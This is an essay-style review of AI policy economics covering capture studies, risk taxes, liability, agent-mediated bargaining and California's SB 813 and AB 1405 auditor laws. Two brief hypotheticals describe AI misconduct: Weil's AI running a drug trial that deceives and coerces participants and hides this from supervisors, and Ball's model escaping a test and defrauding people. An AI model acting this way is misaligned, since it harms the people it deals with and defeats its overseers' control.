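Callander offers a theory, and interviews by Wei and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence about what companies were doing. The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, along with one current and one former congressional staffer. Four were with experts in Europe. No interviewee worked at a company that develops general-purpose models, because the researchers chose not to contact anyone who did.

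The interviewers showed each expert a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, in 13. Ten interviewees mentioned influence over academic research, and only four named donations and gifts as important at the time.

Agenda-setting here means influencing which problems and solutions officials think about. It is less formal than agenda control, the power to decide which proposals come to a vote. The interviewees said that companies told officials regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China, or steered discussions of risk towards some uses of AI and away from others. The former congressional staffer said that companies liked to argue about technical details, where officials were at a disadvantage, and compared this to debating strategy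 with the military using the military's own statistics.

Companies can also set the agenda by acting first. Several interviewees thought that voluntary measures, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and companies' 2023 commitments to the White House, were becoming the default model for regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) similarly argue that companies' safety and privacy techniques, including evaluations and methods for aligning models with human intentions, also serve as tools for influencing the law. For example, a company might run its own safety tests and then tell lawmakers that compulsory ones would be redundant.

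That argument could be right. If a company's tests are as good as the ones a law would require, the law adds little except a guarantee that the company will keep running them. That guarantee matters because a company under financial pressure can drop a voluntary test. California's SB 53 provides part of that guarantee by penalising developers that break their own published promises. But developers write those promises themselves, so the law makes a voluntary practice mandatory without settling whether the practice is good enough.

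Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules, and they disagreed with the popular account that AI companies seek barriers to entry. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that developers hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had nothing to protect. The other thought that regulatory barriers mattered little when training a model cost a billion dollars. The first reason looks weak now that states write laws for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The second is still plausible, at least for anyone trying to build a frontier model from scratch.

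Most interviewees also didn't believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many were concerned about how much influence industry had. Wei and colleagues likewise warn against declaring capture while the debates are still going on.

Interviews like these can reveal methods of influence that leave no public record, but they are poor evidence of how common each method is, because the researchers chose interviewees partly through referrals and convenience and prompted them with a list. The figure of 15 out of 17 therefore doesn't mean that agenda-setting accounts for most of the industry's influence. People at advocacy groups may also be quick to notice lobbying against rules they want, while someone at a developer might describe the same lobbying as an attempt to correct a mistake in a bill.

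The interviews also took place when no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Since then the EU's AI Act has come into force and three US states have passed safety laws, so the fear of having no rules has proved wrong in those places. Congress still hasn't passed a statute of its own. The fear of weak rules is harder to assess, because the laws are new.

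### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a much more alarming conclusion. They listed 27 mechanisms that enable capture, in five categories, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 of these at random from an expert-compiled collection of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, between late 2023 and early 2025.

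The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 articles. The most frequent categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, such as playing down risks, and what they call "elusion of law", which includes ignoring existing laws or interpreting them in self-serving ways. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed closely by complaints about red tape.

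The count doesn't measure how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues say it wasn't meant to. They also make no claim about whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. Reporters can write only about lobbying they learn of, so a low figure might mean there was little lobbying or that the lobbyists were discreet.

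Many of the instances also fall outside regulatory capture as most economists use the term. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may be breaking the law, but doing so doesn't change the law or influence the people who enforce it. Another mechanism on the list is a government adopting the industry's framing of an issue. Companies may have persuaded officials to do that, but a minister in a country with slow growth has reason to worry about competitiveness even if no one lobbies her.

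Two people read each article separately and at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35, they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed their differences and dropped the cases they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable way to build a classification, and the list of mechanisms could be useful to investigators. But with so much initial disagreement, another team could easily have counted 150 instances or 350. The study gives little support to the conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which would require evidence about particular rules and what they would have contained without the industry's influence.

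The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, observes in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that much of the industry fought California's SB 1047 even though the bill covered only the largest companies and a narrow class of models. Corrosive capture predicts that the leading developers would oppose such a bill, while entry-barrier capture predicts that they would support it. But opposition alone doesn't prove capture, even though the governor later vetoed the bill.

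### What companies put in writing

A regulator can also lose control of a decision by depending on the industry for information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this information capture in 2010. Regulated companies submit so much technical material that officials can't check it all, and groups with smaller budgets can't respond to it. An agency might receive 2,000 pages of test results from a developer a month before a deadline and adopt the developer's summary.

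US agencies are open to industry influence because they must normally publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from the public, and consider those comments before deciding. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to look for signs of information capture. They collected submissions on 40 federal dockets, which are the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. Removing mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared companies with other commenters.

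Holding comment length constant, companies cited less evidence than every other kind of organisation, and only individuals cited less. A company's comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one of the same length from a university or a civil society group cited more than nine. Companies relied mostly on websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate.

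If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's, so the result counts against this form of information capture, at least in the public record. The interviews by Wei and colleagues also give it little support. Only one expert mentioned information overload, while nine mentioned companies managing information, usually by withholding it. One example was how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. A company that withholds its best evidence would also submit comments with few citations, so the study of comments does not rule out withholding.

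The finding has limits even for the public record. Trade associations, which represent companies, cited about two-thirds more sources than the companies did and relied heavily on legal and government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest that the industry divides the work, with associations making the formal case. The study also left out extra attachments, such as appended reports, which would contain some of the bulkiest technical material. And because it held length constant, it excluded one way a rich company could swamp an agency, which is to write much more than anyone else.

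The researchers found no reliable difference between companies and other commenters in how much they cited their own work, although they had expected companies to do so more. About half of company comments cited the company's own work. Of the 779 commenters the researchers examined, 38 accounted for 55 percent of self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were companies. An official worried about one-sided evidence should therefore pay attention to these frequent self-citers, whatever their sector.

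None of this shows who influences the rules. Tran and colleagues couldn't test the effect of the comments, partly because many of the dockets never led to a rule. Research on other industries is mixed. Some studies that Tran and colleagues review find that businesses influence final rules more than other groups do. But Alexander Love, who examined 854 federal rules, found that in about two-thirds of the passages where agencies cited a comment, they didn't change the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, and Love thinks this helps agencies defend the rule in court.

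The study also doesn't cover private meetings, since a docket contains only what people are willing to submit for publication. A company could send an agency four pages with hardly any sources and make its real case to a senator in private. The three state safety laws were passed by legislatures, and a federal comment file would reveal little about the bargaining there. Records of meetings exist in some places. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. That figure measures access, but not what industry asked for or whether it got it.

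## The view that governments should put a price on the harm

The state safety laws tell developers to publish frameworks, report incidents, and hire auditors. Companies can lobby over each of those duties, and lawmakers may pick the wrong ones. Economists in the Pigovian tradition would instead have governments charge each developer for the danger it creates and let it find the cheapest way to reduce that danger.

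### The calculation

Let B be what a developer expects to earn from releasing a model, p the chance that the release causes a disaster, and H the harm the disaster would do to everyone else. Without regulation, the developer releases the model whenever B is above zero. Society gains only if B is greater than pH. If the government charges the developer pH, its profit becomes B − pH, which is positive in exactly the cases where society gains. (This assumes that the developer captures all the benefits. If patients or customers gain as well, the government should subtract their gains from the charge.)

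If a release would earn $1 billion but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $50 trillion in harm, the charge is $5 billion, so the developer cancels the release. If safeguards cut the chance to 1 in 100,000, the charge falls to $500 million, and the release is profitable as long as the safeguards cost less than $500 million. The developer therefore has a reason to look for precautions that no legislator has thought of.

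But the regulator has to get the probability right. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 and the regulator estimates 1 in 100,000, it charges $0.5 billion and the release proceeds, although society should expect to lose $4 billion on it. The decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 1 in 50,000, and nobody can estimate the odds of an unprecedented disaster that precisely.

### Waiting to learn more

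One response to an unknown risk is to go slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage there continues. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

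In this model, gradual adoption is best. If every sector switched at once and a disaster followed, the economy would be stuck with many harmful uses. Starting where the damage would be smallest lets people learn about the risk before taking on more of it, and adoption can speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent initial chance that a disaster lies ahead, an average wait of 20 years if it does, and damage worth one to five times a sector's output. They also assume that half of the sectors that switch to the new technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one lies ahead falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years it falls to about 3 percent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. At 3.8 percent, it should take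 almost 60 years.

A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, damage rises with capability, so a technology that improves faster can also do more harm. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little in comparison. The result holds only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology does good. Even then, faster growth can justify quicker adoption in the early years, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

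Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this in a given sector is

τ = µλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here µλη is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back, and (δ − γ)Q is the yearly damage that the company doesn't bear, where Q measures the technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, converts the growing losses into a single sum in today's money.

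In a sector where the damage would be three times output and the company would bear a third of it, Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers give a starting tax of about 71 percent of the sector's output at the slower growth rate. At the faster rate, the tax starts at five times output, which amounts to a ban. A tax this sensitive to a growth forecast would be very hard to set, and companies would have good reason to dispute the forecast.

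A single tax rate for every sector wouldn't solve the problem either. Companies adopt the technology first where their own losses would be smallest, and those may be the sectors where everyone else's losses would be largest. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low, perhaps in combination with a tax.

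The assumption that least fits frontier AI is that society learns just by waiting, however few people use the technology. Callander assumed nearly the opposite, that people learn about most effects through use. If he is right, a slow rollout also slows learning, and 40 years is much too long for uses that society can easily reverse.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Developers may also honestly believe that their models are safer than the regulator thinks. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* why this is a problem for taxes.

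In the example of the $1 billion release, suppose the regulator puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and the developer puts it at 1 in 100,000. If the law makes the developer pay for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay $0.5 billion and goes ahead. The regulator expects $5 billion of harm and would have stopped the release. Charging the developer $5 billion in advance avoids this problem, because the developer must pay that amount regardless of its own estimate of the risk.

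An advance charge works less well when the regulator also has to decide how many people should try the model first. A trial provides information about the harm but also causes some of it. An optimistic developer expects good results and worries little about harm during the trial, so it wants a larger trial than the regulator does. For example, if the regulator wants 500,000 testers, a tax per user that brings a slightly optimistic developer down to that number might still leave a very optimistic one enrolling 5 million. The right rate depends on what each developer believes, which the regulator can't observe. The regulator can't rely on asking developers either, because they would owe less tax if they claimed to be more pessimistic.

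Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of testers instead. The regulator first compares the benefit to one more user with the expected harm to everyone from that user's adoption. If the benefit is larger, the developer may release the model to the whole public at once. Otherwise, the regulator caps the number of testers, setting a higher cap when the trial's results would be more useful and a lower one when each tester adds more expected harm. After the trial, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator doesn't need to know what any developer believes, because every developer more optimistic than the regulator will enrol as many testers as the cap allows.

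A tax could produce the same result if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the approved number, but it would then effectively be a prohibition.

The proposal's value depends on the regulator's judgement, because Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer was right, the policy keeps a useful model from the public. The researchers accept that making developers pay for actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree. They also call regulatory capture a significant risk, although the regulator in their model has no interests of its own.

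The trial also has to reveal the danger, and a few hundred thousand testers might not include the one person who would use the model to build a weapon. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the model after a bad result, so the regulator has to decide based on the expected harm alone.

Developers sometimes limit a release even when no law requires it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as the kind of trial their theory describes. But in their model, a developer that chooses the size of its own trial makes it larger than is best for the public. Anthropic's decision shows that voluntary restraint is possible, but not that its limits were strict enough.

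### Making developers pay afterwards

Courts could partly take the place of a tax. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability is a better fit for AI than a tax. A carbon tax is practical because officials can measure emissions and estimate the damage per ton, while tracing a particular flood to a particular power station is almost impossible. With AI, Weil thinks it is hard to say in advance how much danger a developer's decision adds, but easier to trace an actual accident to the system that caused it.

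Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The law already treats some dangerous activities this way, and *Your AI Breaks It?*, his essay for the magazine Noema, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under the more common negligence standard, a developer that follows established precautions is safe from lawsuits. Strict liability also gives it a reason to invent better precautions, which matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable.

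Liability stops working when the harm is greater than the developer can pay. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose at most $100 billion, even if it causes $50 trillion in harm. On a 1-in-10,000 risk, its expected bill is $10 million, or 0.2 percent of the $5 billion in expected harm, so it goes ahead with the $1 billion release. It also has no financial reason to buy a safeguard that would halve the damage, since $25 trillion in harm would still bankrupt it.

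Weil's solution is for courts to charge for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident could have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages, on top of compensation.

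This works only if dangerous systems usually fail in a small way first. If every such release led to a near miss, an award of $5 billion would make the developer in the earlier example expect to pay $5 billion. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $50 billion. If fewer than one in 20 did, it would have to exceed the developer's $100 billion, and part of the risk would again cost the developer nothing.

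Weil admits that his proposal works poorly if such warnings are rare. A supporter of the approach, writing in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, concedes that developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. The supporter would base punitive damages largely on how closely the small harm is connected to the large one, so that preventing the first also tends to prevent the second. A court would find that connection hard to measure.

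American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to make them many times larger than the compensation. In the drug trial the ratio is 200 to one. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax these limits. He also answers the complaint that a jury can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A regulator, he says, has to make a similar estimate before anything has gone wrong, while a jury at least has a failure to study. That is a reasonable answer, although a jury that has just heard from a hundred injured people may not estimate the odds calmly.

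Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, and to buy more of it for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find affordable insurance, or raise enough capital to insure itself, couldn't deploy the model. The premium would resemble a tax paid in advance, at a rate set by the insurer. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so the expected payout on a $200 billion policy against the same 1-in-10,000 catastrophe is only $20 million. Insurers may not want to cover AI at all. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude it from corporate policies.

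Liability has a political advantage over a tax because companies can't donate to the juries that award damages. But they can ask legislators to limit those awards. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American nuclear power producers and required them to insure up to the cap, leaving the public to bear any damage above it. Weil rejects this as a model for AI because engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, but no one can yet say the same of the most capable AI systems.

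### Would the developers' own deaths be enough to deter them?

Some people argue that human extinction isn't an externality. An AI system that killed everyone would also kill its developers, so they already have every reason to prevent that.

A developer's own exposure to the harm gives it much too weak a reason to limit that harm. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer that suffers from the harm like anyone else counts only one person's loss, while a government that cares about everyone counts the whole population's losses. In a world of eight billion people, the developer therefore ignores almost all of the harm.

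Suppose 1,000 owners and executives would share the $1 billion from a release equally, and the release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. If each of them values their own life at $10 million, each expects to lose $1,000 and gain $1 million, so they go ahead. If everyone else's life is worth as much, the expected loss to the world is $8 trillion. Even at $100,000 a life, it is $80 billion. The insiders could make this choice without being reckless or indifferent to death, since people accept small risks to their own lives for much less than $1 million. Concern for their families and for strangers would narrow the gap, but it would have to be very strong to close it.

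The argument is right that ignorance is a separate problem. Developers who go ahead because they have misjudged the danger may need better evidence more than a tax. But the two problems make each other worse, because a company that bears a tiny share of a loss has little reason to spend money finding out how likely that loss is.

Extinction also rules out collecting damages afterwards, so a government that wants to price this risk has to charge for it before the release or after a near miss.

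### Why companies may prefer almost anything to a tax

Companies can lobby over a tax rate too. In the $1 billion example, the developer would cancel the release if the regulator put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, but would make a profit of $500 million if the regulator put it at 1 in 100,000. The developer would therefore be willing to spend almost $500 million to persuade the regulator to accept the lower figure. A finance ministry that had come to rely on the revenue might also resist a charge high enough to stop releases.

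In a 1975 article, Buchanan and Tullock tried to explain why governments so often control pollution with direct limits when most economists recommend taxes. Their answer, as Yohe summarises it in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, was that the people subject to regulation prefer limits and have the political means to get them.

An example shows why firms have this preference. Ten factories each make 100 tons of a chemical and sell it at $10 a ton, which just covers their costs. The government wants to cut the total from 1,000 tons to 800, and buyers will pay $13 a ton for the smaller amount. If each factory gets a quota of 80 tons, it makes $3 a ton above its costs, or $240, and no newcomer can enter and compete the profit away. If the government instead charges a tax of $3 a ton, buyers still pay $13 and output falls to 800 tons, but the government collects the $2,400 and the factories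 make no extra profit. The air is equally clean in both cases, but the factories will prefer the quota and may even ask for it.

The record of American environmental policy up to the 1990s fits this fairly well. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, found that the United States had relied mainly on direct standards, usually much stricter for new sources of pollution than for existing ones. When it used markets, it nearly always gave existing polluters free, tradable permits. Its acid rain programme auctioned less than 3 percent of the permits. European governments used environmental taxes far more often, but typically set them too low to reduce pollution. So polluters' influence doesn't always prevent a tax, though it may help explain a low rate.

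Other explanations are possible. Keohane and colleagues note that Buchanan and Tullock assumed firms would get the policy they wanted, and that nobody had yet verified this family of theories with data. Yohe adds that economists' general preference for taxes is not entirely well-founded when regulators are uncertain about costs and benefits, so a government may have good reasons to choose a limit. In another comment on the article, Main and Baird (1976) found a mistake in its analysis of two consumers who face equal quotas, but the mistake is separate from the argument about firms' profits.

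For AI, the closest equivalent to the chemical quota would be a fixed number of free licences to train frontier models. Existing developers could profit from these licences but would lose money under a charge on risk. A charge would also be harder to use against small competitors than the fixed compliance costs that worry critics of entry-barrier capture, because a startup with a weak model would owe very little. But a startup with a dangerous model would owe the same $5 billion as the largest developer and would find it much harder to pay.

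### What governments have taxed so far

No government appears to have adopted a charge on the risk of AI catastrophes by late 2026. In a July review, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) found a growing number of proposals to tax AI, but most were meant to share its profits or pay for its effects on workers and electricity supplies. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that large AI companies pay a one-time tax in stock to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wanted technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Virginia's lawmakers had gone furthest, approving what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

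These measures may be worthwhile, but they wouldn't serve the purpose of a Pigovian tax on catastrophic risk. A company would owe the same one-time tax in stock however carefully it tested its next model. Electricity use is easy to measure and is a sensible basis for charging companies for the strain they put on the grid, but it is a poor measure of danger. A harmless chatbot with 100 million users can consume far more power than a specialised model that helps a few people design a pathogen.

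Faivre and Cen see two practical advantages in taxation that don't depend on estimating the danger exactly. The revenue could pay for inspectors and technical experts, whom governments struggle to afford. The Senate can also pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other legislation needs 60 votes. A tax on AI risk would therefore need fewer Senate votes than the independent agency that Callander proposes. The absence of such a tax is consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's theory that industry resists taxes, but also with the simpler explanation that nobody knows what the rate should be.

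## The view that bargaining and private oversight can replace regulation

A government that taxes AI risk has to estimate its size. Economists in the Coasian tradition would rather let the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it agree on a price, since each side knows its own costs better than an official does. Related proposals would have private bodies compete for customers and do the inspections that government agencies do in other industries.

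### The rancher and the farmer

Coase's 1960 article, *The Problem of Social Cost*, gave figures for his example of the cattle and the crops. One steer destroys a ton of crops a year, two destroy three tons, three destroy six and four destroy ten. A ton is worth $1. Suppose also that the rancher has room for four steers and makes $2.50 on each before paying for any damage.

If the rancher is liable for the damage, she keeps two steers, because a third would earn $2.50 and destroy $3 of crops. She pays the farmer $3 and has $2 left. If she isn't liable, she would like to keep all four. But giving up the third and fourth would cost her $5 and save the farmer $7, so he can offer her $6 to do it. He won't pay her to give up the second, which earns her $2.50 and does only $2 of damage. She keeps two steers either way, and the neighbours' combined gain is $2. But she ends up with $11 instead of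 $2 when she isn't liable, and the farmer is $9 poorer.

Economists call this result the Coase theorem. It requires clearly defined rights, parties who know what the damage costs them, and bargaining that costs nothing. Coase's main point was that bargaining always costs something. The deal over the two extra steers creates a gain of only $2. If lawyers would charge $3 to write it, the rancher keeps four steers, and the damage cancels out everything the steers earn. Making her liable would then be better, if courts are cheap enough. A legal limit of two steers might also work, if officials could find the right number and enforce it for less than $2.

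Coase therefore wanted economists to compare the actual results of arrangements such as private deals, a single owner for both farms, government regulation, and putting up with the harm. He thought regulation was especially likely to help when many people suffer the harm, as with smoke, because private deals are then very expensive.

### Bargaining through AI agents

AI might make those deals easier to reach. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that everyone have a personal AI agent that learns their preferences and negotiates for them in a fraction of a second. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind. He writes in a personal capacity, but his employer could profit from such agents and would have to obey the central controls he opposes.

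In one of his examples, a family with an asthmatic child lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent broadcasts a high price for diesel fumes, and each truck's agent either pays it or finds another route. If a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents can form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. Organising would then take hardly any effort, which would weaken Olson's explanation of why large groups lose to small ones.

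Krier admits that agents can't decide who starts with which rights. He would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. He also accepts that wealth affects the result, because a poor farmer who needs cash may sell the right to clean air cheaply. Krier suggests public subsidies for poor people's agents, and equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions.

Lower transaction costs can also create new problems. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to make searching, communicating and contracting easier, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. A commenter on Krier's essay gave an example from hiring. A tailored job application used to be a sign of the applicant's interest because it took effort to write, but now anyone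 can send hundreds.

### Bargaining over a catastrophe

The release in the earlier example would earn its developer $1 billion and do $5 billion of expected harm, or about 63 cents for each of the world's eight billion people. If people have a right not to bear this risk, the developer can't afford to buy their consent, so it cancels the release. If the developer has the right to go ahead, everyone else could pay it $1 billion to stop, or about 13 cents each. Agents that charged a tenth of a cent per person could handle the negotiation for $8 million, so Krier is right that cheap bargaining would remove a real obstacle.

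But each person would still prefer that others pay. One contribution of 13 cents almost never decides whether the release goes ahead, so an agent loyal to its user would keep the money. The agents could instead sign a contract that takes effect only if everybody contributes, but then a single refusal would block it.

Holdouts are also a problem if people have the right to refuse. Suppose a much safer model would earn $1 billion and cause only $10 million of expected harm. If the developer needs everyone's consent, any one person can demand most of the profit in return for agreeing.

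Krier proposes that a neighbourhood facing a new building form a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software makes the builder one offer at a common price. He argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating. That seems too optimistic if everyone must agree, because the common price then has to satisfy the most demanding homeowner, who can raise it by asking for more. If 99 owners would take $10,000 and one insists on $50,000, the builder must pay $5 million, although the owners' minimums total only $1.04 million. Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim, which discourages bluffing about a house. But someone who puts a very high price on staying alive probably isn't bluffing. The remaining option is to let a majority bind everyone else, which brings back the political problems bargaining was supposed to avoid.

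Future generations can't take part in the bargaining, since no agent can learn the preferences of people who don't exist yet. If half of the $5 billion in expected harm would fall on them, a developer could buy the consent of everyone alive for $2.5 billion. A release worth $3 billion would then go ahead, even though it would leave present and future people together $2 billion worse off.

A promise to compensate people later has the same weakness as liability, because no developer could cover the loss. People would have to demand payment in advance, and to do that they would need to know the odds, which regulators can't estimate.

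Krier doesn't claim that his system could handle such cases. He writes that someone who plans to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", and that the state should prohibit actions that create catastrophic risks. His proposal might replace many rules about noise, traffic and buildings, but it leaves the need for rules about frontier models roughly unchanged.

### Licensed private regulators

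If the state must set limits on catastrophic risk, it could still pay or license others to enforce them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball, then a fellow at the AI policy organisation Fathom, proposes a government commission that licenses several private bodies to write safety standards. A developer may choose one of these bodies and submit to annual audits. In exchange, the developer is protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its model, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would still be liable if the model itself escaped from a test and defrauded people.

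Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI developers should not have to pay for everything that people do with a general-purpose technology. He also doubts that lawsuits compensate victims efficiently. He says about half of the money awarded goes to lawyers and other costs, whereas the federal vaccine-injury scheme delivers an estimated 85 percent to the injured.

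Competition is supposed to make the private bodies cheaper and more inventive than a single agency, but it could also make them lenient. Suppose a strict body costs a developer $20 million a year and a lax one $5 million, and both provide the same legal protection. As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove protection from every developer that body has certified. If losing protection would cost the developer $100 million, it will avoid the lax body only if it thinks the chance of revocation is above 15 percent a year. The commission might hesitate to revoke a licence because doing so would also punish careful developers that had chosen the same body. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct.

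The scheme would also reduce what certified developers have to pay for harm they cause. That may be a good trade for the public if certification is rigorous, but if it is weak, the public loses the right to sue and gets little in return. As one alternative, Ball suggests limiting the protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million, which would preserve the threat of a lawsuit for the accidents that worry safety advocates most.

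Ball's proposal draws on Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their plan, the government sets goals for licensed private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them but can choose which and switch. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the companies buying oversight. Their plan is harder to escape than Ball's because a dangerous developer can't simply stay out.

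### What California enacted

California tried to turn these ideas into law with SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, meaning that it promoted the bill from outside the legislature. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a 2025 version would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Later versions replaced this with a state commission that would set safety standards.

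The law Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the presumption nor the commission. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs an existing state agency to designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire one. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers therefore get much less legal protection than Ball proposed, and have less reason to volunteer for an audit.

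AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). Auditors can't review their own earlier work or audit a company in which they have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at that company for the work being audited. Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit, whereas Illinois will. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for later requirements.

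The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for a hearing that July, lists no frontier developer among the bill's supporters or opponents. The supporters included Omidyar Network, several advocacy groups and Eticas, an algorithm-auditing company that could gain customers from the bill. The trade association TechNet opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. BSA, a software trade association, opposed an earlier version of another bill, AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing was immature. OpenAI is a member of BSA, but that doesn't establish OpenAI's own view of AB 1405.

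The Chamber and TechNet had made a similar argument against AB 1405 in 2025, saying that AI auditing lacked standards and professional oversight. SB 813 was an attempt to supply those standards. The Chamber now objected that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise, and TechNet objected that each state would write different rules. Both concerns are reasonable, but if the industry opposes audits because they lack standards, and also opposes a body to write those standards, it will go without audits for a long time.

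The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 813 by 31 votes to 7, and it accepted the final one by 37 to 0. Support may have grown because legislators removed what industry disliked, because they became more worried about AI over a summer of security incidents, or for both reasons.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

SB 813 lets verifiers accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. Credit-rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they made from mortgages, and a bank that disliked a preliminary rating could go to another agency, so an agency that became more cautious risked losing customers. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006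 were later downgraded. Payment wasn't the only cause, since the agencies had also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationally.

California's ban on conditional payments deals with only part of this problem. Suppose a verifier has five customers, each paying $4 million a year. A critical report on one of them doesn't reduce this year's fee, but if that customer then leaves, the verifier loses a fifth of its revenue. With so few frontier developers, the verifier would struggle to find a replacement.

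Reputation should counteract this, because a verifier that nobody trusts is of little use to a developer. This works best when mistakes are discovered quickly. If a verifier approved 300 releases that each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance that a disaster had exposed it would still be only about 3 percent.

The prospect of a future job can also influence auditors. The bill digest that CalMatters publishes for AB 1405 describes a ban on auditors negotiating for or accepting a job with a company while they take part in its audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company afterwards might still go easy on it.

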